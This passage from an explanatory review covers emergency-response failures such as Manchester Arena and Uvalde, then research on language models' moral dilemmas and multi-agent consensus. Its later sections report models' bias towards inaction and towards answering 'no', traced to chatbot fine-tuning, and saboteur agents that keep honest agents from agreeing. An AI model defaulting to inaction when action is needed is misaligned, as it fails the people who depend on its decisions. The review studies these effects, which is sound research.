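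An episode in October 2020 helps to separate the two explanations. England had introduced tiers of restrictions, and the coordinating group had agreed to seek the same tier for the whole county. Elected politicians then became involved in the decision for the first time, and after some lobbying, one area ended up in a different tier from the others. The partners had worked closely for seven months, but any strong shared identity they had formed did not prevent the split once local political interests diverged. The officials credited personal relationships with repairing the damage, so identity may help a group recover from a conflict of interests even if it is not strong enough to prevent one.

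The forum was large from the start and mostly functioned. Trouble tended to follow when newcomers had their own aims or lines of authority, as with the care regulator in April, the national Joint Biosecurity Centre in the summer and the politicians in October. This fits the idea that conflicting aims and unclear authority do more harm than the number of parties alone.

Tighter deadlines would have helped little, because the government often changed its instructions too fast. On 31 October, the day the whole county entered the second tier, the prime minister announced a national lockdown. Local officials learned of it from the media, and their publicity about the second tier became useless.

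National government officials might describe events differently, but Radburn and colleagues did not interview any. The two main interviewees are also co-authors and helped to check the analysis. The interviews were a good way to learn how local officials experienced central control, but a poor way to find out whether those officials ever dithered, since people may not notice or admit that. Radburn and colleagues show that a crisis response can go wrong for reasons other than decision inertia. Because they did not measure inertia or shared identity, they do not show that inertia was absent, or that it is unimportant in the first hour of an attack.

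One official in the study suspected that government was handing responsibility for the pandemic to local bodies so that those bodies would take the blame if infections rose again. If the official was right, fear of blame can lead one organisation to pass a decision to another, as well as make commanders hesitate.

Police and ambulance staff in Manchester were surrounded by injured people and had little time to look around, which is enough to explain why they were slow to notice that the fire service was missing. The identity account may apply here too, since they might have noticed sooner if they had thought of the fire service as part of "us".

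### Hindsight and the choice of disasters

Inquiries judge decisions after the outcome is known, and knowing the outcome changes how people judge them. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, and they were largely unaware that it had influenced them. Everyone who judged the Manchester response knew that there was no gunman and no second bomb. If there had been either, Berry's decision to gather his crews three miles away might have looked wise.

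Evidence of what people believed at the time reduces the risk of judging them with hindsight. Smith and the unarmed officers stayed and worked in the City Room, and cameras recorded much of what happened there, so they did not invent their confidence afterwards. The case against waiting at Uvalde relies even less on hindsight, because officers heard shots and knew that a teacher had been hit.

An explanation of why a commander hesitated deserves less trust than the chronology if it relies on memories collected years later. The criminal investigation did not need the commanders' accounts, so Sexton made his first witness statement two and a half years after the bombing. The Manchester Arena Inquiry considered such delays unsatisfactory. Even some basic facts were reported wrongly. In March 2018 the chief constable wrote to Kerslake that the police had told the other services about Operation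 Plato, and the force had to correct this on the next working day. Kerslake's report also said that a fire control operator had opened the action plan for a bomb, and the control centre established only in August 2020 that nobody had opened it.

Another problem is that these cases were chosen because the response failed. Public inquiries don't examine the commander who held crews back for ten minutes and lost nobody, or the one who sent them straight in and was lucky. If most successful responses also had an overloaded duty officer and several meeting points, these would explain less of the failure in Manchester than they seem to. Saunders heard that similar things had gone wrong in earlier exercises, which makes it less likely that the failures in Manchester were a one-off, but doesn't show how often the same faults do no harm.

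A successful response can help explain failed ones, but only a little if investigators pick it because it succeeded. In March 2023 police in Nashville, Tennessee, entered the Covenant School, went straight towards the gunfire and killed the attacker about a quarter of an hour after the first emergency call. Like the officers in Uvalde, they were supposed to go straight for the attacker, so the comparison suggests that the rule can work. But the attacker was in an open area upstairs, so the officers did not have to go through a classroom door to face a rifle. To find out what difference the door, the commander or the number of agencies made, researchers would need a list of attacks chosen without regard to how they ended, with the time of the first officer's arrival and the time of entry for each.

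## Language models choosing between two harms, alone and in groups

Researchers can put the same dilemma to a language model hundreds of times and change a few words, which they can't do with a real disaster. They have used this to test whether models are as reluctant to act as people are, and whether several copies of a model become less reluctant when they discuss the problem.

### A preference for doing nothing

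*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the choices of people and language models in 22 dilemmas. The people were a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and the other nine set self-interest against the common good, for instance in a drought.

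In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, according to Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). This detail matters because a preference for inaction is easy to confuse with respect for rules. In a standard dilemma, the option with the best consequences is an action that breaks a rule, and the option that keeps the rule is an omission (Baron and Goodwin, 2020, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*). Someone who won't push one person off a bridge to save five may be obeying a rule or may prefer not to act.

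The models seemed more altruistic than people, but partly for the same reason. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on as they were.

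The models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose you are in an important meeting when your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?", but the models often answered "no" to both. With everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. The two studies that tested for this bias had samples of 474 and 491 people, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). Such a model might answer "no" both to a commander who asked "Should we evacuate?" and to a colleague who asked "Should we keep people indoors?"

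### Where the two biases come from

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a product such as a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its original training on text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no".

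Maier attributes the bias to companies training chatbots on what they and their users consider good behaviour, and to people rating answers one at a time, so that they won't notice when two answers contradict each other. Centaur's results suggest that the problem comes from this kind of fine-tuning, not fine-tuning in general. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and a model with no chatbot training might answer such questions partly at random, which would make any bias harder to see.

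### The injured deer

In October 2026, Lee, Song and colleagues published *OMIT the Action*, which introduces a larger test called OMIT. The test asks about each dilemma in two ways. In one example, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. A friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend.

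In both versions, answering "no" means doing nothing, which leaves the deer suffering in the first and lets it die quickly in the second. A model that favours a quick death should therefore answer "yes" and then "no", and one that opposes killing the deer should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times counts as omission bias, while answering "yes" both times counts as *action bias*, a preference for intervening whatever the result.

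Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier collection from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, eight models chose inaction in both versions of these dilemmas 30% of the time, compared with 17% for a random sample of the larger pool. The results therefore apply to contested dilemmas and would overstate the bias toward inaction in ordinary ones.

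The table gives the results for those eight models and for five that Lee and colleagues added later (marked with an asterisk). Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
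| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6* | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3* | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o* | 6% | 9% | 85% |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had less omission bias than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the original eight models, but it chose action in both versions 23% of the time, so it gave contradictory answers in 29% of the dilemmas. That was more often than Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3.5 27B, which both had more omission bias. The problem persisted in two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, though both are older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

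GPT-4o's low score is surprising, because Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in four models, including GPT-4o. The two studies used different dilemmas and measures, and wording can make a large difference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A model's omission bias is therefore better understood as a score on a particular test than as a fixed trait.

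### Doing nothing or saying no?

"No" always means inaction in OMIT's questions, so a model that tends to say "no" will seem to have omission bias. This weakness matters more in light of the earlier study. Separating omission bias from a tendency to say "no" would take four questions about the deer.

| Situation | Question | Answer from a model that always prefers inaction | Answer from a model that always says "no" |
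| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The friend is waiting | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No | No |
| The friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

OMIT includes only the first and third questions, which the two models answer identically. Some of the omission bias in the results may therefore be a tendency to answer "no", and some of Gemini's action bias may be a tendency to answer "yes".

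The difference would affect how to design an emergency system. If a model is reluctant to act, designers can make the safer option happen automatically unless the model intervenes. If it tends to say "no", that default could have no effect, and designers should instead ask it to choose between named options.

### Can a prompt remove the bias?

The models in the main test had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving any reasoning. Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked for reasoning first. The table shows averages for the original eight models.

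| Prompt | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

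Reasoning reduced omission bias only when it came before the first answer. When the models had to give a tentative answer first, the bias got worse, even though the prompts told them to consider the other side. Lee and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model starts with a cautious answer and then uses its reasoning to justify that answer. If so, asking a model to reconsider could strengthen its bias toward inaction.

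Step-by-step reasoning also overcorrected roughly one case for every four it improved. Of 517 cases in which a model had chosen inaction in both versions, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to action in both versions. Stating a principle first cut the rate of inaction in both versions from 27% to 11% across seven of the models but raised it from 49% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B, a large exception that the averages don't show.

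Eliminating all bias may not be the right goal for designers. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some biases are useful, and that one could judge a bias by how well it works in practice. A slight preference for inaction may suit an agent that often misreads situations and can't undo its actions, but it would be dangerous in an agent that controls an evacuation while smoke is approaching.

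### Difficult choices and confident answers

A model might be expected to waver when both options violate something it treats as important. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper, tested this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 15 times on three kinds of choice that psychologists had already used with people:

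- *Taboo trade-offs* set a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit.
- *Routine trade-offs* set two ordinary values against each other, such as higher pay against a shorter commute.
- *Tragic trade-offs* set two sacred values against each other. In one of these, a chief executive can pay for safety at a factory or for cutting its pollution, but not both.

The models gave tragic trade-offs an average difficulty rating of 4.69, about twice the 2.30 they gave taboo ones. People in the earlier research had split roughly evenly between the two options in tragic trade-offs, but the models chose the same option (workers' safety in one scenario, flood prevention in another) in 52 of 60 runs. They marked the neutral midpoint of the scale in only six runs, compared with 31 for the routine trade-offs.

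Hubbard and colleagues' evidence that the models are more certain than people is weaker than it looks. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so we should expect more agreement. The models' average answer was also less extreme for tragic trade-offs (2.65) than for taboo ones (1.48), on a scale where lower numbers mean a stronger preference for the first option. They leaned towards safety without fully committing to it. The favoured option came first every time, and Hubbard and colleagues do not report swapping the order.

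These results are consistent with the findings on omission bias. The chief executive had to fund one project or the other, so doing nothing was not an option. A model can be reluctant to intervene and still choose readily between two interventions.

Other research suggests that models are less decisive when they can compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 15 models dilemmas with two options, then added others. Some proprietary models chose a compromise in about half or more of their decisions. But the models rarely chose one when they advised on safety and security, which fits their preference for workers' safety in the Harvard experiment.

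### Options that cannot be ranked

Some philosophers think that a person can be torn between two options because the options are *incommensurable*, and that many AI agents can't recognise this. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the usual test, which is to improve one option slightly. If the improved option still isn't better than the other, the two were not equally good, because any improvement would have broken the tie.

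Suppose evacuation would injure 30 residents and 60 rescuers, while sheltering would injure 60 residents and 30 rescuers. An agent that counts every injury equally would rate the two options the same, and would choose evacuation if it injured one fewer rescuer. A commander who thinks there is no single correct way to weigh residents against rescuers might be torn even then.

Wang argues that an agent designed to maximise a score can't be torn in this way, because one option always scores higher or the two score the same. Listing every option that no other option beats on all counts doesn't help either, because the list can include exact ties and pairs in which one option is obviously better.

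Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reasonable sets of weights and letting it prefer an option only if that option is better under every set. In the example, evacuation does less harm if residents get 60% of the weight, and sheltering does less if they get 40%. Sparing one rescuer would not change either result. The agent could then recognise that the choice was hard, but it would still need a tie-break rule to act before the smoke arrived. Wang accepts that an agent sometimes has to decide without recognising hard choices, as when driving, because handing each one to a human could be dangerous.

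The argument may not apply directly to language models because, as Wang points out, they predict text and do not maximise a score over real options. The Harvard experiment can't settle whether it applies, since a midpoint answer could mean that the model rates the options as equal, treats them as incommensurable or is avoiding the question.

### Copies of a model discussing a dilemma

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes models' moral judgements. The study used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three Qwen models, each alone and in groups of two or three copies. A model on its own wrote an argument and rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In a group, the copies discussed the decision for six rounds, trying to reach a consensus, and then each rated it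 privately.

Discussion made the models more accepting of direct harm for a greater benefit, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The coefficient for these *personal* dilemmas was 0.594, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as for a model alone. For example, if a model alone had a 30% chance of rating a decision above 4, a group would have about a 44% chance. Ratings did not change significantly in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

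All six models shifted in this direction on the personal dilemmas, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Overall, groups of two and three did not differ significantly. The shift may not have turned disapproval into approval, since the average solo ratings were all below the neutral point of 4, ranging from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, one of the Qwen models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from being in a group. A model on its own gave one answer, while a model in a group wrote six messages, read the replies and then answered again. A fairer comparison would have a single model extend and reconsider its own argument six times. In the deer experiment, step-by-step reasoning alone made single models more willing to act.

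### How the shift differs from the human one

Human groups are also more willing than individuals to accept harm for a greater benefit. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues, which found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did but cared about moral rules just as much. The groups were also no more inclined to act for the sake of acting.

Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the same kind of questionnaire. Averaged across the six models, groups gave significantly higher ratings only when acting did the most good and broke no rule. That resembles the human result, but the pattern varied by model. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more accepting of breaking a rule when doing so did the most good, and Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some actions with the worst overall outcome.

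A second questionnaire separately measured support for *instrumental harm* (harming some people to help others) and *impartial beneficence* (equal concern for everyone). *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) had found that most of 15 models, answering alone, rejected instrumental harm and favoured impartial beneficence. In groups, five of Keshmirian and colleagues' six models became significantly more accepting of instrumental harm.

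They also report that groups became more impartial overall, but none of the models showed a significant increase in impartial beneficence, and three showed a significant decrease. The evidence that groups became more tolerant of harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became more impartial.

### Does discussion cure inaction?

The results don't show that discussion would correct any excessive reluctance to act in single models, even if groups are more willing to accept harmful action. Keshmirian and colleagues found no overall change in the preference for inaction on the questionnaire that measured it separately.

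Another set of dilemmas compared harm caused by acting with harm allowed by not acting. After discussion, Qwen3 and QwQ rated harmful action as more acceptable, Qwen2.5 rated it as less acceptable, and three other models did not change reliably. The increases for Qwen3 and QwQ have identical coefficients, standard errors and test statistics, which looks like a copying error. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 became less accepting of harmful inaction, which might make them readier to step in, while Qwen2.5 became more accepting of it.

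Agents don't always change their minds in discussion. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that pairs drawn from Claude, GPT and Gemini usually agreed on everyday dilemmas in the first round, and that some models changed their verdicts much more often than others. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve agents acted out the jury from *12 Angry Men* and tended to keep their opening positions. The paper attributes this to how intensively the models were trained on human feedback, not to their size. If every agent starts with the same preference for inaction, the group may quickly agree to do nothing.

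To test the remedy properly, researchers could ask a group all four questions about the deer before and after a discussion, and compare its answers with those of a single model given the same amount of time to reason. They would also need to let the agents act and make delay harmful, because Keshmirian and colleagues asked only for ratings, so no group could act too late.

One example shows that rating a choice as acceptable is different from making it. An enemy doctor gives a parent 24 hours to hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment, and will take both if the parent refuses. Two copies of a model first rated the acceptability of choosing one child at 2 and 3 out of 7. By the fourth message, one of them had introduced the idea of "moral resilience", and the remaining eight messages mostly repeated it in different words. Their ratings rose to 6, and one copy gave a 7 in private.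 They agreed that the parent could acceptably choose, but they weren't asked which child to choose and didn't name one.

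## Language-model agents trying to agree on a common choice

Groups of language-model agents can fail to settle on an option even when none of them cares which one is chosen. Several experiments leave out the moral difficulty and test only whether the agents can all choose the same option. In the worked model, agents had to guess what the others would choose, but most of the agents in these experiments can talk to each other.

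### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number. In each round, every agent proposes a number and writes a few sentences to justify it. The agents then read each other's proposals and vote to stop or continue. Suppose four agents start with 7, 19, 32 and 44. In round one they will probably propose their own numbers and vote to continue, and in round two some might move to 19. The game ends when at least two-thirds of the agents (three of these four) vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

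The group succeeds only if all the agents hold the same number when the vote passes and at least one of them started with that number. These four could succeed with 19 but not with 25, even if they all chose 25 as a compromise. No agent benefits from any particular number winning.

Berdoz and colleagues ran the game 600 times without hostile agents, using the Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

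| Runs | Ended in valid agreement |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model | 15.8% |
| Larger model | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Larger model, warned about possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Larger model, not warned | 75.4% |

Most of the groups that failed ran out of rounds. Few stopped on a wrong number or while still holding different ones, so the main problem was liveness, the ability to reach a decision at all. Their agents were still exchanging messages, unlike agents that silently block one another by holding resources the others need.

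A very simple program could solve this problem in two rounds. Every agent would propose its starting number, then switch to the lowest number proposed. Since they all see the same proposals, they would all choose the same number. The language-model agents had no such tie-break rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing, which doesn't help when every proposal is different.

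### How much do these failures mean?

The effect of the warning is hard to interpret, because the prompt without it also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. That reassurance may have helped as much as leaving out the warning did. Either way, suspicion seems to make agreement harder even when all the agents are honest.

The effect of group size is also unclear. Each agent starts with its own number, so larger groups have more options as well as more members. Four agents start with about 4 different numbers on average, and sixteen with about 14. If the runs were evenly divided between the group sizes, groups of eight succeeded about 45% of the time, almost as often as groups of four.

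The strict rule about starting numbers may have contributed to the timeouts, though it can't directly explain them. The voting prompt had agents judge whether they had agreed on a valid starting number, but their record of the game mainly covered the previous round. By round 20, an agent may have had no way to tell which numbers were valid, so a group that had settled on 25 could have kept voting to continue.

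Both models are also small and from the same family. The larger succeeded more than four times as often as the smaller, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what much stronger models would do.

### Rules borrowed from older software

Berdoz and colleagues also added between one and four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one saboteur sharply reduced success. The saboteurs rarely got the group to accept a bad number, but they often prevented it from agreeing at all. The voting rule made this easier because stopping required two-thirds of the agents to vote for it. With four saboteurs among twelve agents, that meant eight votes, so every honest agent had to vote to stop.

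Computer scientists call an agent *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including maliciously. They have known since 1980 that when all the agents in a group can message one another directly, a method that guarantees agreement exists if and only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. Even when such a method exists, a group of language models may still not find it.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical method could help. They used fifteen honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, and the task was again to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Before an agent saw the proposals, a filter removed a fixed number of the lowest and the same number of the highest.

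With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every trial. Without it, groups of 21 agents failed in all ten trials whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds, even though fewer than a third of the agents (six) were saboteurs.

The filter also helped when every agent was honest, raising the agreement rate from 60% in ten trials without it to 100% in ten trials with it. If the filter removes six proposals from each end of a list of fifteen, an agent sees only the middle three. These tend to be close together, so all the agents aim for nearly the same narrow range.

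The saboteurs in this experiment were told to push towards the extremes, and the filter removes extreme proposals. A saboteur that stayed within the range of the honest proposals might get past it. The filter also works only when the options have an order. It could work with two options. If nine agents favour evacuation and six favour sheltering, removing six votes from each end leaves only votes for evacuation. But it would have been useless for choosing among the four meeting points in Manchester, because places have no highest or lowest.

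Without a filter or saboteurs, Anand and Pappas's groups agreed in 60% to 90% of trials. They did much better than Berdoz and colleagues' groups of sixteen, even though they used a weaker model. Anand and Pappas accepted any shared number, held no vote on stopping and told the agents to move towards the bulk of the proposals. Some of the failures in Berdoz and colleagues' earlier game therefore probably came from its rules and instructions.

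### Stable and passing majorities

A group that stops as soon as most of its members agree may settle on a wrong answer. Suppose two of three agents answer 17 to a maths problem and the third answers 13, which is correct. A majority vote at this point would choose 17. Instead, the agents read one another's reasoning, and one of the two who answered 17 finds a mistake and switches to 13.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for a rule that sets how many agents must give the same answer and for how many rounds in a row. With both set to two, the group accepts 13 only after two agents have given it in two consecutive rounds. Language-model agents need this precaution because they can change their answers, whereas in classical software a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted.

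Under this rule, the system cancels the remaining work once enough agents have agreed for long enough, so not every agent has to finish. This can save a lot of time. On competition maths problems, the slowest of three models took about 371 seconds per round and the fastest about 6. Across four sets of test questions, the method was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as the alternatives, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

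Ruan and colleagues also criticise fixed limits on the number of rounds, because they waste time on easy problems and cut off work on hard ones. The agents needed about two rounds for school maths but about four for the competition problems.

However, the stability rule does not guarantee a decision. Ruan and colleagues prove that their basic protocol eventually produces an answer, but the proof doesn't cover the two extra settings. If three agents hold three different answers, or keep switching, no answer will qualify. The rule also takes at least one more round than a simple vote, which matters if smoke is approaching.

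The proof that answers never get worse also relies on the doubtful assumption that an agent shown several solutions will do at least as well as the best of them. In Ruan and colleagues' own test, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the competition problems rose from 3% to 54% after it read DeepSeek-R1's solutions, still below the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 scored by itself.

When agents are choosing the least bad option, a lasting majority is weaker evidence that they are right than it is in maths, because the choice may contain no mistake to find. A majority can also last because the agents are copying one another, which *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports is a common fault.

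### When agents want different outcomes

In a real emergency, the parties usually care which option is chosen. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 stories about high-stakes situations such as military escalation, each structured as a game with two players and two options. Each model played against a copy of itself, without discussion, and the paper reports how often the pair reached the best total outcome. Three of the games resemble the problems in a control room.

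| Game | What the players want | Pairs reaching the best total outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | To choose the same option | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | To choose the same option, though each has a different favourite | 47% |
| Chicken | To hold out while the other gives way, though it is disastrous if both hold out | 77% |

In the coordination game, the copies matched partly because they tended to pick whichever option came first. In a version that stated the payoffs, they matched 85% of the time, but that rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the options. The list order had served as an accidental tie-breaker, which fails if two agents receive the options in different orders.

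Battle of the Sexes has the same structure as the worked model's dispute between the police and the fire service. On average, the models did no better than players choosing at random, who would match half the time. GPT-5 Nano matched only 23% of the time. Copies of a model can do that badly because two copies that reason in the same way from opposite positions tend to choose opposite options. Either both insist on their own favourite or both give way.

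Cobben and colleagues also tested arrangements that might help, such as a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. Across all the games, this raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93% in the six models tested. The mediator was only text added to the story, so the result shows that models will follow a credible recommendation but doesn't show whether a real mediator would give a good one.

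Letting the players exchange messages or sign contracts backfired in the game of Chicken. The share of games in which both players held out rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models often held out after reading that the other player would give way. An offer to give way helps if only one player makes it, but if both do, each may rely on the other's offer and hold out.

All of these pairs chose once, so they could not adjust. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave groups of 36 agents up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. According to the instructions, each agent would earn £0.20 if everyone chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chose the other and nothing if they failed to agree. In most games, half the agents preferred each colour. Each agent could see only its network neighbours' choices.

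Six open models, which anyone can download and run, agreed in 7.6% of their games. People playing similar games have succeeded 18% to 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a much stronger model, agreed in 129 of 180 games, or about 71%. The difference is even larger in the six conditions that all the models played, where the open models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. The poor results of small models in the number game therefore don't generalize to strong models, even when the agents have competing preferences.

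Factors other than stronger reasoning also helped agents agree. When agents could send messages to the whole network, those running Qwen 2.5 3B, the smallest model, agreed in all 30 games, while those running the 72-billion-parameter version never did. Agents running the larger version nearly always kept their preferred colour unless a large majority of their neighbours had chosen the other. ChatGPT's agents gave up their preferred colour more readily, and their messages described what was happening elsewhere in the network.

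Groups can also get stuck when agents follow their neighbours. In a network of nine tight clusters of four, ChatGPT agents never agreed when they could not send messages. Once everyone in a cluster has chosen red, an agent that follows its neighbours has little reason to switch, even if the next cluster is blue. When agents could message their neighbours, 18 of 30 groups agreed.

### Do larger groups find it harder to agree?

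Other experiments fixed the number of options at two, which avoids the main problem with comparing group sizes in the number game. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked agents to choose between two opinions with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current opinion and chose again.

The probability that an agent chose opinion A was close to ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where m is the share of agents who favour A minus the share who favour B. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose A or B.

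Even if everyone already favours A, an agent that chooses again has a small chance, roughly e^(−2β), of picking B. A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average. This average stays below one only if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of N, a threshold of 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger pull towards the majority, but in most models the pull weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Above these sizes, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with group size.

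Groups can also agree when no agent sees the whole group. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues' *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible set of memories, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

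Nearly all the groups settled on one word, however large they were. The main exceptions were large groups of Llama 3.1 agents, which could stay divided indefinitely when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

Group size had a stronger effect on which word won. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but among groups that agreed, "African" won in 60% of those with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

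Someone who tests an emergency system with three agents could therefore wrongly predict what thirty would choose. A slight tendency to choose sheltering, unrelated to the smoke, could make a large group almost certain to shelter.

Larger groups of agents sometimes agree more often than smaller ones. When agents in the colour game could message the whole network, those running Mistral Large agreed in 28 of 30 games with 36 agents, but in only 10 of 30 with 20 agents. Those running Qwen 2.5 3B agreed in all 30 games with 36 agents and in 18 of 30 with 20. Group size alone seems to matter less than how many options the agents have, what they can see and how readily they follow a majority.

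### What happens when the time runs out

A round limit ends a discussion even if the agents haven't agreed, as when the agents in the number game still hold three different numbers after round 50. To get a decision anyway, the designer has to add a *default*, an option that takes effect automatically if the agents don't agree in time. If the agents that control the traffic signals and read the smoke sensors still disagree at their limit and there is no default, residents get no instruction.

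A limit can still encourage agents to agree in time, provided they can keep track of it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud, and the agents had no clock of their own. Two copies of a chat version of GPT-5.1 made a deal in 4% of negotiations when told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when also told the time remaining at every turn. When the limit was a number of turns, they made a deal in about 99% of negotiations.

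A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown, although it contained no information about the time left. Among other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals with or without a countdown, and Qwen3 8B spent so long reasoning before each message that it had few chances to make an offer.

Allowing more rounds is unlikely to help much. In the colour game, most groups that agreed did so before round 30, and those that hadn't by then were usually stuck. Switching to a default at that point would have prevented few agreements, although ChatGPT's agents often needed longer in the tight clusters.

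The choice of default can affect bargaining. Suppose option A, the police's favourite in the worked model, takes effect automatically at the deadline. The police have no reason to accept B, so the fire service should accept A immediately and avoid the harm from waiting. The services can decide quickly, but whoever set the default has effectively made the decision for them.

A fairer default might be a coin toss at the deadline, but this can encourage delay. In the worked model, each service loses 2 fewer points on average with the toss than by giving way, so both would wait for it unless the delay lost them more than 2 points. Tossing the coin at the start would be better.

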